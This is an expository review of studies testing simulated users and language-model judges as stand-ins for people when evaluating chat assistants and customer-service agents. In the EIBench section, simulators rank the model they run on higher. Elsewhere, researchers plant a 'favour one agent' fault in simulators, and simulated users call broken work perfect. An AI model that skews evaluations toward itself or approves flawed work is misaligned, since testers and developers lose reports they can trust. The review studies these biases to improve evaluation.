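Dou and colleagues built SimulatorArena from 909 conversations between 107 paid workers and nine assistants from 2024 that are now out of date. In 450 conversations the assistant tutored the worker through a maths problem, and in the other 459 it helped the worker write an email, a blog post or a creative piece. The workers chose the problem or topic and rated the assistant from 1 to 10 at the end. GPT-4o then played each worker in a new conversation with the same assistant, and another version of GPT-4o rated the result.

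A simulator given only the task and some background wrote tutoring messages that averaged 90 words, while people's averaged 16. Dou and colleagues therefore added a profile of the person, covering traits such as message length, requests for clarification and reactions to suggestions. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing.

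The profiles came from the same real conversations whose ratings the simulation was supposed to reproduce. A profile can record a person's frustration, which the assistant may have caused. If the simulated user then acts frustrated too, the rating may fall because the profile contains information about how the real conversation went, and someone testing a new assistant wouldn't have that information.

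The correlations also use 27 points, because each of the nine assistants counts three times, once per difficulty level or type of document. Some of the agreement may only mean that hard problems get lower ratings with any assistant. Someone choosing between assistants needs the correlation across the nine overall scores:

| Task | Plain simulator | Simulator with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.97 | 0.88 |
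| Writing | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The plain simulator already ranked the tutors almost perfectly, so the profiles could hardly improve the ranking. For writing, neither simulator's ranking was clearly better than chance.

The likely reason is that people rated most of the writing assistants almost equally. The tutors' average ratings ranged from 5.6 to 8.4, but seven of the nine writing assistants scored between 8.4 and 8.9. The other two, small models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, scored much lower. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which depends on the size of the differences as well as their order, was 0.93 in writing with the profile. So the simulation apparently distinguished assistants with large differences in quality but failed to order the near-ties. Even 51 human conversations per assistant were not enough to order those reliably.

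Dou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the real conversations, which shows how much of the disagreement comes from the judge. On the 27 points, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing. When a simulated user also replaced the person in the conversation, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. The simulated user therefore added little to the judge's own error in tutoring but a good deal in writing.

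A later benchmark in the same paper used one fixed set of profiles for all assistants, which is closer to how a tester would use a simulator. The table compares the benchmark's tutoring results with the original human results for six assistants.

| Assistant | Rating, people | Rating, simulation | Correct answers, people | Correct answers, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | 66% | 76% |
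| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 65% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | 70% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 50% | 46% |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 79% | 51% |

The simulation raised GPT-4o mini's rating by a full point and slightly lowered Llama's. Claude's lead over GPT-4o mini shrank from 0.64 to 0.10. The share of correct answers changed even more unevenly, rising 19 points for GPT-4 Turbo and falling 28 for Phi-3 medium. These comparisons are rough because the problems had a similar mix of difficulty but were not the same, and each figure comes from about 50 conversations or fewer. Phi-3 medium's figure from human users is also unusual because Dou and colleagues excluded conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution at once, which left only 33. Still, the bias seems to vary across assistants, and a tester would need it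 to be constant to trust small differences.

No simulator could predict single conversations well, because people's experiences differ too much. In 12 of the 34 cases where two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer. Training may help simulators predict average scores, as *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators' ratings track SimulatorArena's human ratings better than prompted simulators' ratings do.

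### Fifteen models and upset users

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models can improve a user's mood and relationship with the model over a conversation of up to eight turns. In each of the 213 scenarios, the model has to comfort someone, refuse a demand without losing the person's goodwill, repair trust after its own mistake, or build rapport with a stranger.

The simulator writes the user's messages and, after every reply, updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship. For each number, the scenario specifies a starting value, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure, which score 0, 1 and −1. If a customer's anger starts at 80 and a good outcome would be 30, a conversation that ends at 55 scores 0.5 for emotion. The final score is the average of the two scores, multiplied by 100 in the published results.

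For comparison, 42 people played the same users. Each person chatted with two unnamed models in parallel and chose the one that handled the situation better. Their 4,416 choices produced a ranking of all fifteen models. Parts of it appear below next to the rankings from two simulators.

| Model tested | Rank with Qwen3-Max as user | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
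| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Each simulator favoured the model it ran on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second when it also simulated the user, and tenth when Qwen3-Max did. The simulator both wrote the user's messages and did the scoring, so either could have produced the advantage.

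When the simulator's own model was left out of the comparison, the rank correlation with people's scores was 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The correlation between the two simulators was 0.93. Checking one simulator against another may therefore reassure testers too easily, since the scores from both can differ from people's in the same way.

The correlation of 0.82 also depends heavily on the weak models. If Qwen3-Max is left out, the same nine models lead both the ranking behind that figure and the human ranking, but the correlation within those nine, calculated from the published ranks, is only 0.35. Correlations usually fall when the range is narrow, but a developer is more likely to be choosing among the leading models than deciding whether GPT-5.4 beats Qwen3-8B, which came last in all three rankings.

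The scores from people and simulators differ most for the two Gemini models. People's choices imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro would win about 60% of direct comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both simulators ranked Claude higher. Zhu and colleagues read some of the conversations and noticed that Gemini often spoke as if it and the user were on the same side, whereas Claude spoke more like an outside helper. They suggest that the simulators gave such cues too little weight.

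People only chose the better of two models, so their choices do not test whether the scores themselves are too high or too low. For example, all fifteen models scored below zero on refusing demands with the Qwen3-Max simulator, which means the simulated users ended up in a worse state than they began. The human choices cannot show whether real users would also have ended up more upset.

Agreement on existing models may also not carry over to a model trained with the simulator. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in conversations with the Qwen3-Max simulator, and its score rose from −22.4 to 22.4, which would place it second on the list of fifteen. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro simulating the user, it scored 16.6, which would place it about tenth. The improvement is large with both simulators, but some of it is evidently specific to the simulator used in training, and people did not rate the trained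 model.

### People in place of the simulated customer

Success rates with simulated users and with people are easier to compare when a program does the scoring. In τ-bench, a customer-service test by Yao and colleagues, a script checks the database at the end of the conversation. Researchers can therefore replace the simulated customer with a person and keep the agent, the tasks and the scoring the same.

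*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. Three people attempted each task, using the same kind of instructions that the simulator receives, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models in the customer's role, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The human figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance does not explain the 14-point difference, even though 77.8% was the highest result from many simulators. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute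 this to the models' trouble following the instructions, not to greater realism. One of the four sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

An average can hide errors in opposite directions, so they also measured calibration within groups of tasks of similar difficulty:

calibration error = Σ *w*_g · | *p*_g(simulated) − *p*_g(people) |

Here *p*_g is the agent's success rate on group *g* and *w*_g is that group's share of the tasks. The error ranged from 8.1 percentage points to 33.9 for the old GPT-3.5, and ten of the 31 simulators were below 11 points. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared separate groups of people in the same way, the error was also 8.1 points, a figure that one simulator matched. On this measure, the best simulators predicted people's results about as well as another group of people did.

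The human results come from cooperative participants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether each person had played the customer properly and kept only the conversations that passed. Real customers are not screened this way, and they want their own problem solved rather than a scripted one. The difference between simulated users and real customers could well be larger than the measured one.

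### Different customers and different ratings

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the person playing the customer wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and explained that it did not remember the order number. The person needed eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o. The table shows how typical such differences are.

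| Share of the customer's messages with | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| polite expressions | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| a change of plan or an alternative request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make the agent's job too easy because they volunteer information and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes. That is plausible, but their comparison does not isolate any one habit as the cause. GPT-4o behaved quite unlike a person, but its calibration error was only 9.6 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest error but was among the least human-like of the general-purpose simulators on the study's overall index.

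Trying to make a simulator more human-like can worsen its calibration. On 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Dou and colleagues also found that the simulators whose messages most resembled people's did not always give the ratings closest to people's. A tester who wants accurate scores therefore has to compare the simulator's scores directly with people's.

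Language models can also take over the customer's job of rating the conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same conversations and survey as the people. One question was whether the agent seemed human-like, with "no", "partially" and "yes" scored as consecutive numbers. GPT-5.1's average score was 1.11 higher than people's. It also gave higher ratings than people on willingness to use the agent again. Its ratings were lower than people's only on whether the task had succeeded, and the difference was slight.

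People often disagreed with the database check too. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of this disagreement arises because the check accepts only one final state. But customers also cannot see the database, so they may leave satisfied without knowing that the agent booked the wrong flight. The two measures can also rank systems differently. *GAUGE* (2026) tested 25 agents with simulated users. Two language models that judged customer satisfaction put OpenAI's agents in the top three, but the GPT-5.4 agents ranked seventh to ninth by verified task success.

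### Regression to the mean in the difficulty groups

*Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, reports worse calibration, partly because of its method. They kept GPT-4o as the agent throughout. First they ran all 115 shop tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's average success rate over three runs ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

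Seshadri and colleagues then compared simulated customers with people on 18 of the tasks. They ran the simulation five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. Nine groups of participants, most with about 40 people, then attempted four tasks each. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of these people on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had completed three times out of five. They conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones.

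However, the same five runs per task were apparently used both to sort the tasks into groups and to calculate the simulated success rates. With so few runs, an agent that completes a task 30% of the time will still fail all five about 17% of the time, which puts the task in the 0% group. Another five runs with the same simulator would bring that group's average above zero. This regression to the mean would make simulated users appear to disagree with people even if the two were interchangeable.

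The results of Yao and colleagues make it possible to estimate the size of the effect. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run but had only about a 25% chance of completing a task eight times in a row. If the tasks' true success rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) that fits both figures, new simulated runs should give these results:

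| Success in the first five runs | Expected success in new simulated runs | Success with people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 13% | 30.8% |
| 60% | about 60% | 39.0% |

Regression to the mean therefore accounts for a bit less than half of the gap on the hardest tasks. It explains none of the gap on the moderately difficult ones, because 60% is close to the average for all tasks. But each group has only three tasks, so luck in the original five runs could have contributed to both gaps.

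On the same assumptions, regression and luck together would produce a calibration error of roughly 10 points even if people and simulated customers behaved identically. That is much of the 15.1-point error for the United States as a whole and most of the 11.7-point error for speakers of Standard American English. Zhou, Sun and colleagues largely avoided this problem by basing each task's difficulty on the average over all 31 simulators.

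Seshadri and colleagues also reran the simulation with an instruction to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another difficulty group. By the same estimate, about 11 tasks would have moved if they had rerun the original prompt, so the result is weak evidence for their view that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt.

### Speakers of different dialects

The differences between groups of people are more robust, because all groups had the same pool of tasks and the same simulated results. Participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English succeeded 39.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, it reached 19 percentage points, although one of those two groups had only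 22 members. The researchers recruited only Black participants for the first dialect and only white participants for the second, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

Calibration error was also higher for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. This partly follows from their success rate of 39.4%. The choice of tasks fixed the simulated average at 50%, so any group with that success rate must have a calibration error of at least 10.6 points.

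For participants aged 18 to 34 in India, the calibration error was 18.9 points, even though their success rate of 46.2% was close to the simulated average. The simulation overestimated success on some tasks and underestimated it on others, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the average. The calibration errors for Kenya and Nigeria were 15.6 and 17.6 points. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

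Failures with simulated customers and failures with people also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers and 24% of those with people. They blamed the customer alone for 40% of the failures with simulated customers and 62% of those with people. Participants misunderstood or skipped parts of their instructions. A developer who used only the simulated conversations would probably try to make the agent carry out requests more accurately, when helping customers state their requests might do more good. Some of the human failures may be artificial, though, because participants had to follow instructions written by someone else, while real customers make their own requests.

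### Wrong levels without wrong rankings

Both τ-bench studies compare simulated users with people for a single agent, so they show that simulated success rates can be wrong, but not that simulation ranks agents incorrectly.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and five simulators kept much the same order of resemblance to people. But no people talked to Gemini, and the comparison ranks simulators, not agents. Neither study tested whether the bias differs between current customer-service agents. The uneven shifts in SimulatorArena and each EIBench simulator's preference for its own model are reasons not to assume that the bias is constant.

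### The same questions with and without a user

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared three kinds of test using the same 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a widely used single-turn benchmark. In the first test, a model answered each question alone. In the second, a person read the question and chatted with the model before choosing an answer, and in the third, a simulated user did the same. The models were GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both since replaced.

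When the models were tested alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, its lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. The single-turn test shows the difference between the models more clearly, but it greatly overstates how much the choice of model matters to someone who needs an answer.

GPT-4o's lead shrank partly because of how people asked their questions. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user submits that answer. In other conversations, the user asked something related and often left out a necessary detail. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o always got the question right alone. In 43% of them the model gave no clear answer,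 in 21% it gave a wrong one, and in 36% it gave the right answer but the person chose another. Llama made more mistakes, which gave people more chances to correct them.

The simulated user was also GPT-4o, which was given the question and told to get it answered by chatting. Chang and colleagues then checked how well each method predicted which questions people would get right. The table shows the correlations for questions they had kept out of the training data.

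| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model answering alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Prompted simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Conversations with the untrained simulator predicted people's results no better than the single-turn test did, and clearly worse for Llama. An earlier simulator with a more elaborate prompt reached 0.50 and 0.43, which doesn't change this conclusion. The untrained simulator rarely reproduced human mistakes, so it made far too many questions look easy.

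Training on conversations from the same study clearly improved the results for GPT-4o, but for Llama the gain over simply asking the model was only 0.04. Such training also requires many conversations with people, which simulation is supposed to avoid. Neither method came near the correlation of about 0.9 that Chang and colleagues would expect if a model's accuracy with people differed from its accuracy on its own only by chance.

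## How simulators and automated judges are themselves tested

Comparing simulated users with people, as the SimulatorArena and τ-bench studies did, takes hundreds of conversations with people. An easier check is to plant a known fault in a simulator or conversation and see whether the score meant to measure quality goes down.

### Simulated users with planted faults

Zhou and colleagues tested measures of simulator quality by planting ten faults in simulated users. One fault, an instruction to favour one agent, changed the agents' ranks. The simulated users were based on real sessions in which people worked with an agent on projects such as web apps, games and designs. A language model wrote a profile of each person, covering their goal, requirements, writing style and what would satisfy them. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that person twice with the same agent, once from the original profile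 and once with a fault added. A measure detected the fault if it scored the faulty versions reliably lower than the unaltered ones.

| Level | What a good simulator does | Planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of agents | ranks agents as real users would | favouring one agent; staying dissatisfied whatever the agent does |
| Groups of users | behaves like real users on average | approving broken work; stopping early; stating every requirement at the start |
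| Single conversations | keeps to the person it plays | pursuing another goal; dropping requirements; changing writing style; changing language; helping to debug |

Measures from four earlier projects did rather badly, and none detected favouritism. The measures from SimulatorArena detected six of the ten faults, as did those from SWE-Together, a test of coding agents. Those from VISTA, a toolkit for simulating users, detected five, and the index from the τ-bench study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none.

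The new measures that Zhou and colleagues propose detected all ten faults, but they designed these measures to fill the gaps they had found, which makes the result less impressive. The scoring also favours large sets of measures, because a fault counted as detected if any one measure in a set detected it. The τ-bench study contributed only one index, so it had the fewest chances to detect a fault.

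Some scores rose when the simulator got worse. One VISTA measure checks whether a simulated user keeps to its goal. Simulated users told to approve broken work scored higher on it than unaltered ones in about 99% of random samples of 100 sessions, presumably because a user who approves everything has few chances to stray from the goal. Simulated users can also be too lenient without such an instruction. In one session, a person wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both images and another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

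One of the new measures, which compares the mix of messages in simulated and real sessions (such as the share that report a bug), also gave better scores to a simulator that stopped early. The unaltered simulator wrote more messages than people do, so cutting its conversations short made them more realistic by this measure. Another new measure did detect early stopping, but it scored the unaltered conversation higher than the shortened one in only 56% of pairs (counting ties as half), where chance would give 50%.

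Favouritism is harder to detect because a conversation with an overly kind simulated user looks like one in which the agent did well. Testers can detect it only by comparing the simulated users' ranking of several agents with a trustworthy ranking they already have, and no such ranking exists for new agents.

Even with a reference ranking, favouritism had a small effect, lowering Kendall's rank correlation with the reference by 0.04 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.08). With SimulatorArena's ratings, the correlation fell by 0.03, but the interval just included zero, so this counted as a miss. The new measure did clearly better at telling biased sets of conversations from unbiased ones. When all the sampled conversations with the favoured agent were biased, it scored the unbiased set higher 99% of the time, compared with 64% for the best older measure. When only a tenth were biased, it scored the unbiased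 set higher 55% of the time.

A measure that detects a fault across many conversations may still fail to identify which ones are faulty. Zhou and colleagues pooled the five faults that affect single conversations and set a cut-off that accepted only 5% of the faulty conversations. At that cut-off, the best measure accepted only 10% of the unaltered conversations.

### Six simulators on 351 real sessions

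To rank agents, Zhou and colleagues have Claude Sonnet 4.6 label each user message after the first as accepting, extending, correcting, redirecting or rejecting the agent's work. An agent's score is

(acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections) / (all labelled reactions + stops)

where a stop is the user ending the session. A user who accepts three pieces of work, extends the task twice, corrects the agent four times and then stops gives a score of (3 + 1 − 4) / 10, or 0.

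For groups of users, the comparison covers the kinds of message, their length and style, how much more often users complain after an error, and how much of the information comes from the user. Simulated users often supply too much information. One gamer told the agent that a buggy screen overlay was "just like not updating", while the simulated version named the faulty function calls and wrote code to fix them. Across all sessions, the Terra simulator's messages contained code about three and a half times as often as real users' messages.

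For single conversations, a language model checks whether the simulated user kept the person's goal, requirements, writing style and standards. The table shows scores out of 100 for six simulators on the same 351 sessions, which came from 348 people writing in 23 languages.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Groups of users | Single conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, played by Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
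| SimulatorArena's design, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile, played by Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile, played by Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's design, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

SimulatorArena's design ranked the nine agents most accurately, although the Sonnet 5 simulator was more faithful to real users on both other levels. The published correlations of 0.67 and 0.44 mean that SimulatorArena's design ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly and the Sonnet 5 simulator ordered 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

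The reference ranking may also be unreliable. It comes from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, but Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions in those too. If it mistakes polite complaints for acceptance, it will probably do so with both real and simulated users, and the two rankings will agree because they share the same error. The formula also counts every stop as a sign of satisfaction, though real users sometimes stop because they are fed up. Zhou and colleagues note that the reference could instead come from human comparisons of the agents.

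Verdicts on single conversations can also be debatable. In another session, a person who wanted to start a video channel asked the agent for ideas and chose alternate history, while the simulated user asked for ideas and chose internet mysteries. The new measure counted this as a major change of goal, but VISTA and SWE-Together gave it full marks. Zhou and colleagues present those full marks as a failure of the older measures. But the person had no topic in mind at the start and might well have chosen differently from a different list.

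### One bad reply in a whole conversation

Even when the simulated user is realistic, the judge may overlook a bad reply. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges on pairs of conversations about the same document. In each pair, one conversation contained exactly one flawed reply. The assistant might contradict itself, evade the question, bury the answer, invent one, forget an instruction, refuse needlessly, or fail to ask what an ambiguous question meant. A judge got credit only if it identified the better conversation, the flawed reply and the type of flaw.

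The assistant faces a similar difficulty in both conversations. For example, if the flawed assistant invents an answer to a question that the document does not answer, the other assistant is also asked a question that the document does not answer, but says so. The judge therefore cannot identify the flawed conversation from the user's questions alone.

Tang and colleagues rate judges and pairs on one scale, much as chess players have ratings. The chance that a judge gets all three parts right is

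1 / (1 + 10^((pair's rating − judge's rating) / 400))

The table applies this formula to four judges and to the median ratings of pairs with the hardest and easiest faults.

| Judge | Did not ask what the user meant | Buried the answer | Invented an answer or refused needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 94% | over 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 79% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 55% | 98% |
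| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22% | 28% | 93% |

These figures are approximate because the formula assumes that a judge identifies all kinds of fault equally well, but the weakest judges labelled far too many faults as evasion. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary conversations, because Tang and colleagues removed the hardest 5% of pairs and all pairs that every judge got right or every judge got wrong.

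The differences between faults are still informative. An invented answer conflicts with the document, and a needless refusal is easy to notice. A confident answer to an ambiguous question looks fine unless the judge realises that the user might have meant something else. But some of these pairs were hard because the "correct" verdict was doubtful. When Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand, they rejected 17 as ambiguous or mislabelled, and 11 of those involved a missing clarification.

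For 100 pairs, judges also scored each conversation separately from 1 to 10, which is closer to how conversation-level scoring usually works. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the flawed conversation more than four points lower on average, while the three weakest judges took off less than one point. So a single bad reply can noticeably lower an overall rating if the judge is good. But the instructions also asked whether the conversation was flawed and which turn was worst, so a judge asked only for an overall impression might well take off less.

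The choice of judge matters a great deal, and a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it judges. Opus 4.7 did worse than the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and four rewritten prompts did not close the gap. GPT-5.5, which had written the conversations, ranked second. When Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. These judges were not simply preferring their own text, since one model wrote both conversations in each pair. Perhaps a model recognises a fault more easily when it would have written the fault the same way.

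### Judges compared with the participants

A judge that finds every planted fault may still be wrong about how the participants felt. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, using 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers. The participants talked for at least 25 minutes and then answered a survey about the conversation. Each conversation has a success score between 0 and 1, based on the survey answers. Four fairly small open models rated the conversations from a recording or a transcript.

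The judge model whose ratings best matched the participants' scores had a rank correlation with them of 0.32. It told the most successful conversations from the least successful in 94% of pairs, but choosing the longer conversation was right in 83%. On a broader sample of pairs, the best judge was right 66% of the time and choosing the longer conversation was right 61% of the time.

When language models were the judges, comparing two conversations directly was not clearly better than rating each alone. Two of the models chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time. Pairwise comparison therefore may not have the advantage with language models that it has with human readers.

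Züfle and colleagues also address the problem that some judges give higher scores than others. A tester runs a new judge on 32 conversations with known human scores and then converts each of its scores *c* with

*t*(*c*) = *μ*ₕ + *σ*ₕ · (*c* − *μ*ⱼ) / *σ*ⱼ

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation on those 32 conversations, for humans (h) and the judge (j). The human scores have a mean of 0.785 and a standard deviation of 0.094. If a judge's scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, its 7.5 becomes 0.879. This makes the scores of different judges look alike, but it leaves each judge's ranking of conversations unchanged, so a poor judge remains poor.

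Züfle and colleagues recorded 200 calls about booking or changing a flight, in which a person talked to one of four voice systems or to a human agent. Raters who had not made the calls then compared them in pairs. Simply picking the shorter call as the more successful one matched the raters' majority verdict in 65.0% of pairs, and no automated judge did better. Individual raters agreed with the majority of the other raters 84.2% of the time. The best judge matched the majority verdict on how human the agent sounded in 67.2% of pairs, compared with 60.4% for picking the shorter call. Rescaling brought the judges' scores much closer together, although many of the judges were hardly better than chance at picking the more successful call.

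*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 models, all now obsolete, as judges of single replies and of whole conversations. Where human ratings were missing, the study used ratings from GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 supplied all the ratings in five of the six collections of conversations, but fewer than half of the rating types for single replies. ChatGPT was the best judge on average, and its scores had an average correlation with the reference ratings of 0.55 for replies and 0.64 for conversations. The higher figure for conversations may therefore mean only that language models agree with each other.

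### Simulators trained on human messages

Language models prompted to play users have usually been trained as helpful assistants, which may be why the users they simulate are so patient and well informed. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced UserLM, a model trained on the user's side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Such training raises the probability that the model assigns to what the person actually wrote next.

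A simulator trained only to continue conversations is hard to steer towards a particular task. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, *Flipping the Dialogue* solved this by also giving the model a short statement of what the user wants. The later paper reports that adding this statement made a simulator built on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model agree more closely with real users on when to complain. Its score rose from 65 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and misplaced complaints.

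Training also makes the simulator much better at predicting what people write. Its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word or word fragment, fell on real user messages from 13.4 with the prompted 12-billion-parameter model to 3.3 after training. But those users were talking to the assistants available at the time, and a tester usually wants to try a new one.

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi and Goldman (2026) tested whether trained simulators can cope with an unfamiliar assistant. They collected more than 4,000 conversations with people shopping for clothes. Each person got either a helpful assistant or one that misread keywords and searched badly, without knowing which. Afterwards, people reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn.

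Meshi and Goldman then compared three simulators built on Gemini models. One had only instructions, one also received examples of similar human conversations, and one had been fine-tuned on such conversations. The examples and training data came only from conversations with the helpful assistant. With the bad assistant, the simulator that had only instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The other two became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people had.

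A bad assistant is harder to tell from a good one if the simulated user stays patient with both, so how a simulator reacts to a bad assistant probably matters more for testing than how natural its style is. A program trained to recognise simulated conversations identified nearly all of them, including those from the fine-tuned simulator, whose grammar was flawless and whose turn-taking was too predictable. However, the bad assistant was deliberately made bad, so the experiment does not show whether the better simulators could separate two assistants of similar quality.

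### Simulators that rate every reply

A simulated user can also judge the assistant's replies. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026), the simulator writes a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply before each new message. The assessment includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and whether the user will complain, praise or do neither. The training data came from WildChat, which contains no such ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated them.

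The simulators read SimulatorArena's conversations with people and rated every reply. The table shows the rank correlation between a simulator's average rating for a conversation and the participant's rating of the whole conversation.

| Size of Gemma 3 model | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training clearly helped the two smaller models, but the gain for the largest was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement was in conversations about writing documents. In maths tutoring, the largest model did slightly worse after training (0.39, compared with 0.42 before). Among the trained models, larger ones did not do better than smaller ones.

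For single conversations, averaged reply ratings correlate at about 0.4 with the participant's overall rating, so they capture part of that judgment but miss much of it. The simulators took no part in these conversations, so the result measures how well they judge conversations, not how well they play the user.

A simulator with more human-like judgment can still write less realistic messages. A 12-billion-parameter simulator trained to produce only the rating, without the other notes, timed its complaints more like a human than the full version did (76 compared with 73 on the same scale), but its messages were less human-like.

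### Assistants trained against different simulators

An assistant may learn the wrong lessons if it is trained with a simulator whose weaknesses real users don't share. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small, three-billion-parameter assistant against different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on user messages from WildChat. Two judge models scored each finished conversation, and the assistant learned to raise that score.

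Afterwards, 283 people worked with two of the assistants on a blog post, a creative text or a personal statement for at least five turns. At each turn they chose the better of two replies, and the conversation continued from the one they chose.

People had no clear preference between the assistant trained with the prompted simulator and the untrained one. They chose the trained assistant 50.6% of the time, with a 95% interval from 46.5% to 54.9%. People chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the prompted simulator 57.3% of the time. Both of these results were significant.

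Suh and colleagues also had each assistant talk to both simulators. The table shows the judges' average scores, out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with prompted simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

A tester using only the prompted simulator would have drawn two wrong conclusions. The first trained assistant appeared to be 20 points better than the untrained one, although people had no preference between them, and the two trained assistants appeared equal, although people preferred one of them. With the fine-tuned simulator, the two trained assistants do differ, by almost 10 points. But it also shows a 12-point improvement from training with the prompted simulator, an improvement that people's preferences did not confirm.

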